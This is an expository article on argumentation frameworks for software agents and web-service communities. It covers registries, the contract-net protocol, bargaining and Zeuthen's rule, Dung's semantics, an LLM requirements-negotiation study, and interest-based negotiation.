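# Argumentation frameworks for software agents and communities of web services

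## Software agents, web services and bargaining by offers

An argumentation framework is a formal scheme for deciding which of several conflicting arguments to accept. Since the 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence have built such schemes into software agents, which are programs that act on their own initiative for a person, a firm or another program. Two agents with different interests can then give reasons for their demands and question or attack each other's reasons, as well as trade offers. In *An Argumentation Framework for Communities of Web Services*, Bentahar, Maamar and colleagues (2007) applied the idea to web services, the programs that firms put on the internet for other programs to use. They proposed that services with the same function, such as flight booking, form communities and argue over membership and its terms. The proposal builds on earlier work on agents, service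 registries, a bidding protocol and the theory of automated bargaining.

### Agents and web services

*Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) adopts the usual definition of an agent as a self-contained computer system that acts flexibly and autonomously in some environment to meet the objectives its designers gave it. An agent is autonomous in that it controls its own internal state and behaviour, and flexible in that it reacts in time to changes around it and also acts ahead of them.

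A traveller in Montreal has to be in Lisbon for a conference on Monday morning. She gives her software agent the dates and a $400 limit for the flight. The agent searches, compares fares and books without asking her at every step. If fares tend to rise on Fridays, it buys on Thursday, and if the airline cancels the flight, it looks for another.

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, assess today's agents, which run on large language models, against a similar list of properties that includes the ability to interact with other agents. They find that such agents react and plan well enough, but they cite critics who object that developers tune the underlying models to answer one user's requests and not to deal with other agents.

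*Web Services Architecture* (2004), a note from the web standards consortium W3C, defines a web service as a software system that supports interaction between machines over a network, with an interface described in a form that machines can process. For example, an airline that lets people book flights on its website can offer the same function to programs through a web service. A program sends a message with the origin, destination and date, and gets back a list of flights and fares. A file in a standard language, WSDL, describes which messages the service accepts, what data they carry and the network address to send them to. The messages follow another standard, SOAP.

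W3C separates the service from the software behind it. An airline can rewrite its booking program in a different programming language, and the service stays the same as long as its function does. The W3C note also calls the underlying software an "agent", though it need not have any initiative. Michael Huhns, a computer scientist at the University of South Carolina, drew the line more sharply in *Agents as Web Services* (2002). A web service does nothing until a program calls it, keeps no model of its customers and has no autonomy. An airline's booking service will quote a fare to anyone who sends a well-formed request, but it will not detect that a regular customer has gone elsewhere and send her a better price. The airline needs an agent to do that, so Bentahar and colleagues couple every web service with one.

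### Registries

Before the traveller's agent can call a flight-booking service, it has to find one. In the design of the early 2000s, a provider published a description of its service in a registry, and a customer's program searched the registry and then connected to the service it chose. The standard for such registries was UDDI (Universal Description, Discovery and Integration). Huhns compares it to a telephone directory with white pages, which list firms by name, and yellow pages, which list them by what they offer. The traveller's agent would look under flight booking, find several airlines and download the technical details needed to call each one.

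IBM, Microsoft and SAP ran a large public registry of this kind, the UDDI Business Registry, for five years. It held more than 50,000 entries when they closed it to new information on 12 January 2006. According to the companies' explanation in OASIS's *UDDI Business Registry Shutdown and Transition*, the registry was meant to prove that the standard worked, and had done so. The companies kept UDDI in their products, and firms went on using it for their internal services. *Shutdown of UDDI Public Registry* (2005), a post on a Microsoft developer blog, calls the affair a tragedy of the commons because nobody funded the registry directly, anyone could publish in it, and nobody checked the quality of the entries.

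The two accounts are compatible, but the blunter one matters more for what followed. A customer's program can learn from a directory that anyone can add to what a service is supposed to do, but very little about how well it does it. W3C had noted a related problem in 2004. People may not trust a machine to choose an unknown provider and give it a credit card number, so agents that search by themselves often have to stay within private lists of services screened beforehand.

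Search engines took over part of the public registry's job. In *Public UDDI Registry*, a thread on the standard's community site, a user signing as Harry asked where to find services after the shutdown. The reply referred him to seekda, a search engine that covered some 27,000 services and did not use UDDI. For language-model agents, the nearest equivalent now is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. As Bădică and colleagues describe it, a server publishes a list of tools with descriptions, and the agent chooses one and sends the server a request to run it. The earlier argumentation proposals, from 2007 and 2008, assume that UDDI registries are available.

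### Composite services and quality of service

The traveller needs a hotel as well as a flight, and perhaps a car. A travel firm can build a trip-planning service by combining other firms' flight, hotel, car and payment services. The result is called a composite service. A client uses it like any other service, sending one request and receiving one itinerary.

The travel firm can usually choose between services for each part, because many perform the same function. They differ in quality of service, or how well they perform it. *Quality Driven Web Services Composition* measures this along five dimensions: price, duration, reputation, reliability and availability. Two airlines may both sell a seat to Lisbon on Sunday, but one confirms in two seconds and the other in twenty, and one occasionally loses a booking. Such weaknesses accumulate in a composite service. If it depends on four services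 that fail independently and are each available 99% of the time, all four are available at once only about 96% of the time.

Picking the best service for each part separately can therefore go wrong. Suppose the trip has a budget of $600, and the booking steps run one after another and must all finish within 25 seconds in total.

| Component | Price | Time to confirm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight service A | $380 | 2 seconds |
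| Flight service B | $300 | 20 seconds |
| Hotel service C | $250 | 2 seconds |
| Hotel service D | $180 | 15 seconds |

The two fastest services, A and C, cost $630 together, which is over budget, and the two cheapest, B and D, take 35 seconds, which is over the time limit. Either mixed pair, with one fast service and one cheap one, meets both limits. In *Combining Global Optimization with Local Selection for Efficient QoS-aware Service Composition*, Alrifai and Risse treat this as a decision problem that grows harder as more providers offer the same function. However, all of this assumes that the sellers' own advertised figures are accurate.

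### The contract-net protocol

The trip service can ask for bids instead of reading advertisements. The standard method for agents is the contract-net protocol, which Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed for networks of processors that share out the parts of a large problem. A processor with a task to give away becomes its manager and announces it with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. Free, eligible processors rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract, and the winner may then split the task and announce the pieces.

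The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002) made a slightly modified version of the protocol a standard. Under its rules, the trip service in the flight booking example sends five flight services a call for proposals for one seat from Montreal to Lisbon, arriving by Sunday evening, with replies due within ten seconds. Two refuse because they have no seats. A third answers late, and the trip service automatically rejects its bid, giving lateness as the reason. The remaining two propose fares of $380 and $300 with their conditions. The trip service accepts one and rejects the other, and acceptance binds the winner to deliver. Finally, the winner reports that it has made the booking or failed to do so. In Bentahar and colleagues' design, the service that leads a community uses this protocol to distribute work among the members.

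Smith's processors all worked toward the same goal, though their criteria for a good match could differ. In his example, a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic, the managers look for sensors spread well over an area, while each sensor looks for the nearest manager. But no processor could gain by inflating its bid, whereas an airline can. An airline that can fly the passenger at a profit for $200 has good reason to bid $380 if it expects the trip service to pay that, and the basic protocol does not let the trip service make a lower counteroffer.

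### Bargaining by offers

In the simplest form of bargaining, one agent makes a proposal and the other replies by accepting it, making a counter-proposal that suits it better, or withdrawing. Jennings and colleagues describe this process as a search through a space of possible agreements, with one dimension for each issue. If the two sides negotiate over fare, baggage allowance and cancellation fee, the space has three dimensions and each complete offer is a point in it. Each agent has a region of deals it would accept and some way of rating the deals inside it.

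The edge of that region is the agent's reservation value, the limit beyond which it prefers no deal. When price is the only issue, this is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will take. The traveller's limit is $400 and the airline's is $200, so any fare in between would leave both better off than no sale. Neither side knows the other's limit or wants to reveal its own. If the regions do not overlap, haggling cannot produce a deal. *An empirical study of interest-based negotiation* (Pasquier, Hollands and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a customer who offers $150 for four days' car hire. The seller comes down from $400 to a final offer of $300, which the customer cannot afford, and they part without a deal.

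Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, asks which strategy is best for each side and which rules lead to good outcomes. A standard example is the monotonic concession protocol, which Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin analysed in 1994. In each round both agents put forward a proposal at the same time. If the proposals overlap, they have a deal. If not, each either concedes something or repeats its last proposal, and when neither concedes the negotiation ends in failure. The protocol leaves open who should concede, and a rule named after the economist Frederik Zeuthen settles that: the agent with more to lose from a breakdown gives way. Each agent's willingness to risk a breakdown is

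(gain from own offer − gain from the other's offer) ÷ gain from own offer,

and the agent with the smaller fraction concedes, by just enough to make the other's fraction the smaller one.

Say the traveller's agent offers $240 and the airline's agent asks $380. The traveller's limit is $400, so she gains $160 at her own offer and $20 at the airline's price, and her fraction is 140/160, or 0.875. The airline's limit is $200, so it gains $180 at its own price and $40 at hers, and its fraction is 140/180, or about 0.78. The airline's fraction is smaller, so it concedes, to just under $360. The traveller concedes next, and the two offers close in on $300, halfway between the limits. Jennings and colleagues report that agents that follow the rule reach a deal that nobody can improve for one side without making it worse for the other. They also report two flaws. An agent can profit by departing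 from the rule at the last step, and the number of calculations per round grows exponentially with the number of issues.

The assumptions are a larger problem. To compare the fractions, the airline's agent must know the traveller's $400 limit, which her agent has most reason to hide. According to Pasquier and colleagues, game-theoretic models generally assume that each side knows the other's preferences, or at least how probable each possible preference is, that this information is accurate, and that computing the best move takes no resources. Some models add an opening phase in which everyone reveals their preferences, but they then need specially designed rules to get honest answers. The approach works well for one seat at one price, but it also needs a numerical value for every possible outcome, which people find very hard to supply once a deal has several issues.

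Heuristic approaches give agents rules of thumb that produce good deals with a reasonable amount of computing, instead of searching for the best strategy. In Dajun Zeng and Katia Sycara's method, an agent assigns probabilities to possible values of the other side's reservation price and revises them after every offer. The model of Jennings and colleagues includes trade-offs. For example, the airline's agent could drop the cancellation fee and raise the fare just enough to make up for it, which leaves the airline no worse off and may bring the offer closer to what the traveller last asked for. Agents in this model can also add an issue when they are stuck, or remove one. These methods do not require an agent to know the other side's preferences, but they assume that it can put a number on the value of every deal to itself and that the other side's offers are a usable guide to its preferences.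 The agents are not guaranteed to find the best available deal, and designers usually have to run simulations to find out how they behave.

Both approaches let the agents tell each other very little. When the airline's agent turns down $240 and asks $360, the traveller's agent learns only that $240 was not enough. It does not learn that the Sunday flight is nearly full while Saturday's is half empty, and the airline's agent does not learn that the traveller would gladly fly on Saturday. Smith found such information useful even among processors that had no conflict to settle. A manager that got no bids could ask why, and the processors could answer that they were busy or ineligible, or that they had ranked the task too low. The manager might then relax its conditions if all were ineligible, or wait and announce the task again if all were busy. Agents with opposed interests have more to explain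 and more reason to mislead. What can they gain by giving reasons as well as offers?

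## What an argument is and when it survives attack

A program that receives a reason has to decide whether to accept it, and the decision gets harder once somebody objects. Suppose a flight-booking service applies to join a community. The lead service, which manages the community and decides on admissions, receives three arguments:

- A: Admit this service, because it is fast.
- B: It is not fast, because it does not deliver the speed it advertises.
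- C: The delays behind that complaint were a network fault.

Most people would let the service in, because B counts against A but C removes the grounds for B. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) turns this sort of judgement into a definition that a computer can apply. Dung started from the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best, and worked out what having the last word means when many arguments attack one another.

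### Dung's abstract framework

In Dung's definition, an argumentation framework is a pair: a set of arguments and a list of the attacks between them. The example has the arguments {A, B, C} and the attacks (B, A) and (C, B), meaning that B attacks A and C attacks B. Nothing else goes in. The wording of the arguments, their premises and their strength play no part, so any framework can be drawn as dots joined by arrows. Dung then defines which sets of arguments an agent can reasonably accept together:

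- A set is **conflict-free** if no member attacks another member or itself.
- A set **defends** an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A **preferred extension** is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- The **grounded extension** is the set that results from accepting every argument that has no attacker, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and so on until there is nothing to add.

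In the example, {A} is conflict-free but not admissible, because B attacks A and A does not attack B. {B} is not admissible either, because C attacks B and B does not attack C. {C} is admissible because C has no attackers, and {A, C} is admissible because C defends A against B. No larger admissible set contains {A, C}, so it is a preferred extension, and it is the only one.

The grounded extension is also {A, C}. C is added first, then A, because C defends A. In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends, and the grounded extension is the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. Here F(∅) = {C}, F({C}) = {A, C} and F({A, C}) = {A, C}.

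Accepting an argument in this sense does not require believing it. C is accepted because nobody has attacked it, even though nobody has checked the network. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, a retrospective that reuses Dung's title 25 years later, gives the example of a person who accepts a supreme court's decision without believing it.

### Mutual attacks

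The network operator now adds argument D, that the network ran normally that week. C and D contradict each other, so each attacks the other. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty, because its construction must start from an unattacked argument. The two preferred extensions are {A, C}, in which the network was at fault and the service is admitted, and {B, D}, in which the network ran normally and the complaint stands. D defends both itself and B by attacking C.

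Dung describes the grounded extension as sceptical and the preferred extensions as credulous. A lead service that uses grounded semantics has no accepted reason to admit the applicant, while one that uses preferred semantics has two coherent positions and still has to pick one. It can check whether A belongs to at least one preferred extension or to all of them, and here A belongs to only one of the two. *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (Castagna, Kökciyan and colleagues, 2024) lists nine solvers, programs that answer such questions for any framework.

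An argument can belong to every preferred extension and still be missing from the grounded one. This happens if we replace D with argument E, that the delays came from a fault in the customer's own software. C and E are rival explanations, so they attack each other, but both attack B. The preferred extensions are {A, C} and {A, E}. Whichever explanation is right, the complaint fails and the service should get in. But the grounded extension is empty, because C and E attack each other and neither can be accepted first to defend A.

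A further argument can break a tie. In Dung's opening example, two countries at war dispute who is blocking peace talks. One side complains that the other's government does not recognise its own, and the other replies that the refusal is mutual. These two arguments attack each other, until the first side adds that the other government is a terrorist one, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first side wins under both semantics. A reply to the terrorism charge could reverse the result, so the outcome depends on when the exchange ends.

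The two semantics agree in any finite framework where no chain of attacks leads back to its starting point. Dung proved that such a framework has exactly one preferred extension, which is also its grounded extension.

### Inside an argument

To find the attacks by itself, a program has to look at what the arguments contain. Bentahar and colleagues build theirs from Horn clauses, which are statements of the form "if p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ, then c". Written with "not" (¬) and "or" (∨), such a clause is

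¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ … ∨ ¬pₙ ∨ c,

and the rule is that at most one of its parts may lack a "not". A plain fact such as "the service is fast" qualifies, and so does "the service is never both fast and cheap". "If the service is fast, it is either expensive or unreliable" does not, because it has two parts without a "not". Computers can work out quickly what follows from a set of Horn clauses. The form also suits admission rules, with the community's conditions as p₁ to pₙ and joining as c.

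Each agent reasons from a knowledge base, the set of statements it holds true, which must be consistent. The 2007 definitions are as follows:

- An **argument** is a pair (H, h). The conclusion is h, and the support H is a consistent set of statements from the knowledge base from which h follows.
- A premise x in H is **relevant** if h no longer follows once x is removed.
- An argument (H′, h′) **attacks** (H, h) if H′ proves ¬h, or if H′ proves ¬x for some relevant premise x in H.

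The three arguments about the flight-booking service then look like this, where "late" means that the service itself caused the delays and "fault" means that the network did:

| Argument | Support | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | fast; fast → admit | admit |
| B | late; late → ¬fast | ¬fast |
| C | fault; fault → ¬late | ¬late |

B attacks A because it proves ¬fast, and "fast" is a relevant premise of A. C attacks B by proving ¬late. So far, these attacks match the arrows in the abstract version.

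But under the definitions, the attacks also run in the other direction. A's support contains "fast", which is the negation of B's conclusion, so A attacks B. B attacks C in the same way, because B's support contains "late". All the attacks are therefore mutual, so the preferred extensions are {A, C} and {B}, and the grounded extension is empty. An attack is mutual whenever the attacker's conclusion is the negation of one of the other argument's premises, as in most ordinary objections. If every attack is mutual, grounded semantics accepts only arguments that nothing attacks, and C's defence of A has no effect.

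One known way to restore the direction of attack is to give arguments different strengths, so that a weak argument cannot counterattack a strong one. Another is assumption-based argumentation, which allows attacks only on statements marked in advance as open to dispute.

A related difficulty is that the rules in a support are very hard to attack, even though they count as premises. In propositional logic, the negation of "fast → admit" is "fast and not admit", so an opponent would have to prove both that the service is fast and that the community should refuse it. An opponent who only doubts that speed is a good enough reason for admission cannot attack the rule. According to the retrospective, the literature often treats doubts about the link between a reason and its conclusion as a separate kind of attack, called undercutting. The 2007 definitions have no equivalent.

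### Redundant support

The relevance condition has a sensible purpose. If a premise does no work in an argument, refuting it should not bring the argument down. The trouble starts when an argument contains more than one sufficient reason. Take the support

H = {p, q, p → c, q → c},

where p is "the service is fast", q is "the service is cheap" and c is "the community should admit it". Without p, c still follows from q and q → c. Without q, it follows from p and p → c. Removing either rule makes no difference either, because the other rule and its condition remain. By the formal definition, then, none of the four premises is relevant, and nobody can attack any of them.

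Suppose the applicant is slow and expensive, and the lead service can prove both. Neither proof attacks the applicant's argument. The lead service could still attack the conclusion, but it would need an independent proof that the community should refuse the applicant, and being slow and expensive does not prove that without a further rule. The applicant's argument, however, attacks both proofs because its support contains p and q. The grounded extension therefore includes the argument, even though both of its factual premises are false, and excludes the two true objections. An agent could exploit this by merging two bad reasons into one argument.

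Bentahar and colleagues' informal description of the test is better than their formal definition, which removes one premise at a time and so misses the case where p and q are both under attack. In the description, an agent whose premise is attacked checks whether the conclusion still follows from all the premises that nobody has attacked. Without p and q, only the two rules are left, and c does not follow from them.

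Many frameworks avoid the problem by requiring the support to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it yields the conclusion. The merged argument would have to be split into ({p, p → c}, c) and ({q, q → c}, c). Every premise of a minimal support is relevant, so the lead service could attack the first argument over speed and the second over price. Minimality would stop an agent from protecting false premises by merging two arguments for the same conclusion, though the attacks would still not be one-way.

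Bentahar and colleagues considered this requirement but rejected it because, they write, it raises the complexity of the reasoning by one level of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how hard they are to compute. This objection does not apply to checking an argument made of Horn clauses. Creignou, Egly and Schmidt (2013), in *Complexity Classifications for logic-based Argumentation*, show that a program can check a Horn argument, including its minimality, in polynomial time, and that the higher complexity arises in unrestricted propositional logic. The program removes each premise in turn and tests whether the conclusion still follows. Bentahar and colleagues prove in their 2007 paper that this relevance test is fast, and an agent could use it to trim a redundant support before sending the argument.

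The 2007 paper also leaves open which arguments an agent should finally accept. It uses Dung's notions of defence and conflict-free sets but does not choose between grounded and preferred extensions, so it does not specify what to accept when C and D attack each other.

### Acceptance computed in a current system

Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, compute both kinds of extension for six agents that run on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2024. The agents negotiate software requirements, which state what a planned system must do. Five of them each argue for one concern: safety, efficiency, energy use, security and privacy, or ethical and legal responsibility. The sixth coordinates them.

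The agents negotiate in pairs for up to three rounds. One proposes a requirement, the other criticises it, and the first revises it. A language model then sorts the record into proposals, critiques and refinements, and three fixed rules supply the attacks:

1. A critique attacks the proposal it objects to.
2. A refinement attacks the earlier version it replaces.
3. A refinement attacks the critique it answers.

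These rules avoid the mutual attacks of the 2007 definitions, because every attack runs from a later move to an earlier one. They also make the order of moves very important, because the last refinement in an exchange has no attacker and so enters the accepted set regardless of its quality. A later stage compares each requirement with a collection of standards and technical references. It flags unsupported requirements for a person to review but does not change their content.

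Cheng and colleagues illustrate the process with a self-driving car. The safety agent proposes that the car combine its sensor data within 500 milliseconds, to leave time for a double check. The efficiency agent objects that the car has to plan its next move within 30 milliseconds. After another round, they settle on a fast check within 30 milliseconds, a slower one that runs in the background, and a fallback in case of trouble.

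The accepted set should contain the final design and exclude the first proposal. One diagram in the paper shows this, but the grounded extension calculated in the text also includes the original 500-millisecond proposal. That calculation is correct for the attacks listed. The final design attacks the intermediate version, which had attacked the first proposal, and the efficiency agent's closing agreement attacks the original objection. With both its attackers defeated, the first proposal is accepted again, just as A was when C defeated B. Cheng and colleagues say that a later stage merges it into the final design and keeps it as a record of the original intent. If each refinement had attacked all earlier versions, not only the latest, the first proposal would have been excluded from the start.

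They tested the system on five case studies (the car, a cash machine, a library, a roll-call system and a bookkeeping system) in 30 runs. The average framework had about 20 arguments and nine attacks. None contained a cycle, so by Dung's theorem the grounded and preferred extensions were identical in every run.

To make the semantics give different results, the researchers added a round in which agents from separate negotiations criticised each other's accepted proposals. This produced one or two mutual attacks per case. In the car example, the efficiency agent's fast design conflicted with the energy agent's limit on power. Grounded semantics rejected both and left the decision to a person. Preferred semantics allowed several extensions, and the system chose one using a priority order that ranked efficiency above energy, so the fast design survived. The table shows the averages over all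 five cases. Coverage is the share of applicable clauses in industry standards that the accepted requirements satisfy, as judged by a language model.

| | Pairs only | Extra round, grounded | Extra round, preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted arguments | 12.4 | 9.6 | 13.4 |
| Coverage of standards | 84.7% | 78.3% | 86.2% |

The choice of semantics therefore matters in practice once agents attack each other, though here the researchers created the cycles on purpose. A version without formal argumentation, which merged the agents' demands according to fixed priorities, covered 98.2% of the clauses. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stricter acceptance, because when the system drops an intermediate proposal, it can lose a detail that the final version does not repeat. They consider this loss acceptable in exchange for decisions that an auditor can trace.

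The researchers measured trace completeness, the share of accepted requirements whose whole history an auditor can reconstruct from the framework, back to the original proposal. Trace completeness averaged 40.9%, ranging from 71.9% for the bookkeeping system to only 19.0% for the car, where safety rules make a full record most important.

The main evidence that argumentation improves explanations is a comparison of 21 requirements that both versions of the system had accepted. Three raters scored how well the material they saw justified each requirement, from 1 to 5. The version with argumentation averaged 4.32 and the version without it 3.07. The raters agreed only weakly, at 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

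The bigger problem is that the raters saw different material for the two versions. For the version with argumentation they had the diagram of attacks and a written history of the decision, but for the other they had only the final list of requirements. Hiding the names of the two methods could not make up for that difference. The result shows that people find a decision better justified when they can see some of the reasoning behind it, but not that Dung's semantics produced the improvement. The raters might have given equally high scores to the plain transcript of the negotiation, or to a short explanation written by the language model. The scores also varied little with the quality of the record, averaging 4.27 for the car requirements and 4.44 for the bookkeeping requirements despite the large difference in trace completeness. The raters judged only the justifications, so the study does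 not show whether the accepted requirements were the right ones for a car or a cash machine.

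## How arguing differs from exchanging offers

Whether reasons help depends on what kind of disagreement the agents have. The lead service and the applicant disagreed about a fact, namely whether the service delivers the speed it advertises, so proof of a network fault could end their dispute. The traveller and the airline disagree about money. Neither has to be wrong about anything, and no proof will make the airline want a lower fare.

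### Persuasion, negotiation and deliberation

The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, in their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*, sorted dialogues by the situation at the start, what each party wants from the exchange, and what the exchange as a whole is for. Parsons, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, apply the scheme to software agents. Four of its types matter here:

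| Type | Starting situation | Each party's aim | Shared aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | Conflict of opinions | Persuade the other | Resolve or clarify the issue |
| Negotiation | Conflict of interests | Get what it most wants | Reach a reasonable settlement |
| Deliberation | A practical choice | Coordinate goals or actions | Decide on the best course of action |
| Information seeking | One party lacks information | Get or give information | Exchange information |

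Giving way means something different in a negotiation than in an argument about facts. According to *Commitment, Types of Dialogue & Fallacies*, a commitment in negotiation is a concession that one side makes to encourage a similar concession from the other, not an assertion that something is true. When the airline's agent lowers its price from $380 to $360, it has not admitted that the seat is worth less. In persuasion, a party that gives way accepts a statement, and the other side can hold that party to what follows from the statement.

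Argumentation-based negotiation moves between these types. In *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation*, van Veenen and Prakken describe a car sale between Paul and Olga. Olga offers a Peugeot for 10,000 and Paul refuses. So far they are negotiating. Olga asks why, and Paul replies that French cars are unsafe, a claim she can dispute. He cites a car magazine, and she answers that it is German and that German car magazines are usually biased against French cars. Paul appeals to the magazine's high reputation, cannot support this, and withdraws his objection. They then return to negotiating, and Olga may offer another French car. The rules would have prevented this if Paul had successfully defended his claim.

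### Kinds of reason

An agent that cannot accept an offer can send a critique, which picks out the part it objects to. *Argumentation-based negotiation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a trade union that rejects a management offer containing a modified pension plan. Because the union sends no critique, management responds with a different pension plan, unaware that the union objects to the offer because it does not reduce working hours.

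A counter-proposal is less explicit about why an offer was rejected. If the airline's agent answers a request for Sunday at $240 with Saturday at $260, the traveller's agent cannot tell whether the day or the price was the problem.

An agent uses a justification to support its own position. In another example from Rahwan and colleagues, a manager rejects an employee's request for a large raise, then accepts it after the employee lists her achievements that year. A justification can also explain why an agent cannot meet a demand, such as when a seller is out of stock until next month or is legally barred from selling the product to this customer.

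In *On Argumentation-Based Negotiation*, Jennings, Parsons and colleagues (1998) write that an argument can change either which deals the listener would accept or how the listener ranks them. For example, if a car salesman convinces a buyer that security matters more than mileage, a car that was second on the buyer's list may now come first.

Negotiators also use arguments that put pressure on the other side. Sycara (1990), in *Persuasive Argumentation in Negotiation*, treated persuasion as central to negotiation and built a model of it into PERSUADER, a program for labour disputes. Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching agreements through argumentation*, later wrote logical rules for six types of argument common among human negotiators. Their example has three self-interested robots collecting minerals on Mars, one with a good camera, one with skilled hands and one that is good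 at navigation.

| Argument | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Threat | Lend me your camera, or I will smash its lens. |
| Promise of a reward | Lend me your camera, and I will help you separate your samples from the debris. |
| Appeal to a past promise | You promised to help me with my samples, and now I need you to. |
| Counterexample | You refuse to survey hot ground because the heat may harm your circuits, but you withstood worse during the blasting. |
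| Appeal to prevailing practice | Another robot worked in the same heat and came to no harm. |
| Appeal to self-interest | If we both dig here at once, we will get almost nothing. If we take turns, you will get half a day's work done. |

The rule for threats requires an agent to know a lot about its opponent. The robot with the hands has asked for the camera and been refused. Before it threatens to smash the lens, it must believe that lending the camera conflicts with one of the other robot's goals, that a broken lens would damage a goal the other robot values more, and that the other robot will find the threat credible. The robot with the camera then considers whether carrying out the threat would also hurt the robot that made it, and whether that robot has a reputation to protect. Some threats are always credible because the speaker has already arranged for the punishment to follow automatically.

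The best argument also depends on the listener. A threat does not work on an agent with no memory, unless the punishment is automatic. The agent will not remember whether the speaker carried out a threat, so the speaker gains nothing by doing so, and the agent has no reason to believe the threat. A counterexample may work better, because it reminds the agent of something it has forgotten. An appeal to self-interest suits an agent that has not worked out all the consequences of its plans.

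Threats are easy to confuse with explanations of consequences. Suppose two agents want the same task under the contract-net protocol, and one tells the other, "If you insist on doing this, the whole job will be late." Kraus and colleagues class this as an appeal to self-interest, because the speaker would not be causing the delay. *The logical handling of threats, rewards, tips* describes a simple test for statements of the form "if you do this, that will happen". It asks whether the speaker will bring the consequence about, and whether the consequence is good or bad for the listener:

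| | Good for the listener | Bad for the listener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The speaker brings it about | Reward | Threat |
| It happens independently | Tip | Warning |

The test correctly predicted 92% of people's classifications. For negotiation, the important division is between tips and warnings, which describe something already true about the world, and rewards and threats, which change what the listener will get and can be invented by the speaker on the spot.

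### The picture and the mirror

An agent can also give information about plans, and so show the other side a way to reach its goal that it did not know about. Parsons and colleagues work through an example with two home-improvement agents:

| | Picture agent | Mirror agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Hang a picture | Hang a mirror |
| Owns | Picture, hammer, screw, screwdriver | Mirror, nail |
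| Methods it knows | Hammer and nail for a picture; screw and screwdriver for a mirror | Hammer and nail for a mirror |

The picture agent asks the mirror agent for a nail and sends its reasoning with the request: it intends to hang a picture, this takes a nail, and the mirror agent has one it can supply.

The mirror agent builds an argument against the request. It intends to hang a mirror, the only method it knows takes a nail, and giving its nail away would leave it without one. Neither agent has said anything false and their statements don't contradict each other, but their intentions conflict. Parsons and colleagues therefore extend the definition of attack beyond contradictory statements, so that one agent's intention that something should happen attacks another agent's intention that it should not. Under this definition, the two arguments attack each other, and they are equally strong.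 The mirror agent prefers its own argument, which serves its own goal, and sends it back as a critique.

The picture agent learns from the critique why the mirror agent wants to keep the nail. It replies that a screw and a screwdriver will also hold a mirror, that it needs neither for the picture, and that it will hand them over if asked. The mirror agent adds the new method to its beliefs. Since it no longer thinks that the mirror requires a nail, its objection no longer holds. It gives up the nail and asks for the screw and screwdriver, and both agents reach their goals.

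If the picture agent had offered a screw and a screwdriver for the nail without saying what they were for, the mirror agent would probably have refused, because it would have seen no use for them.

In Walton and Krabbe's terms, the whole exchange is a deliberation, because the agents are trying to agree on a joint course of action. They also negotiate over the nail, and one persuades the other by sharing information. But the example relies on each agent believing whatever the other tells it, giving away anything it does not plan to use, and accepting any proposal it cannot argue against. An airline and its customers do not behave like this. If the mirror agent had doubted that a screw would hold its mirror, the exchange would have stalled.

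### Asking what the car is for

The picture agent learned about the mirror only because the other agent objected. In interest-based negotiation, agents deliberately ask about each other's goals. Roger Fisher and William Ury developed the method for human negotiators, on the theory that people reach better agreements when they discuss what they need as well as what they demand.

Pasquier and colleagues give a second version of the example in which a customer and a seller failed to agree on a four-day car hire when the seller would not go below $300. The seller again asks for $400 and the customer offers $200, but this time the seller asks why the customer needs the car. The customer wants to drive to Sydney for a conference. The seller points out that a flight would be cheaper, the customer asks for a ticket at $250, and the seller agrees.

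Pasquier and colleagues assume that the seller makes $100 on the car at $400 and $100 on the ticket at $250, so the car costs the seller $300 to provide and the ticket $150. The seller's final offer in the failed negotiation was its break-even price, so even a more skilful negotiator could not have got the car for less. With the ticket, the seller makes the same $100 it would have made on the car at its opening price, and the customer can afford the price.

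A little algebra shows which deals become reachable. For any product x, let c(x) be the seller's reservation value and v(x) the buyer's. The two can agree on any price p for which

c(x) ≤ p ≤ v(x).

Suppose that getting to Sydney is worth $290 to the customer, whether she drives or flies.

| | Seller's minimum | Buyer's maximum | Prices both accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | $300 | $290 | None |
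| Flight | $150 | $290 | $150 to $290 |

As long as the agents discuss only the car, no deal is possible. Once the customer has explained her goal, they can consider every product that would achieve it, so the possible deals are those in any row of the table. If the amounts in the table stay the same, disclosing the goal can add deals but never remove any.

However, the amounts may change. Another customer might be ready to pay $275 for a car. Once she learns that she can fly for $250, she will no longer pay that much unless she values having the car for its own sake. Learning of a new option cannot reduce the total gain available across everyone who might supply the trip, because people can always ignore it, but it can reduce a particular seller's share. A firm that rents out cars and does not sell flights would lose this customer by giving her the same helpful answer. The seller in the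 earlier example had a reason to be helpful because it made the same profit either way.

The customer also has to be mistaken or ignorant about something. If she had known how cheap flights were, she would have asked for a ticket at the start. The model of Pasquier and colleagues lets agents ask what something is for at several levels. The car is for getting to Sydney, and the trip is for attending the conference. If she only wants to hear one talk, a video link might do, and she would need neither the car nor the flight.

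### The case for arguing and the objections to it

Rahwan and colleagues argue that what agents want depends partly on their beliefs, which are often incomplete or false. Agents can correct these beliefs by exchanging reasons. They can then reach deals that they would have missed by trading offers alone, or reach better deals.

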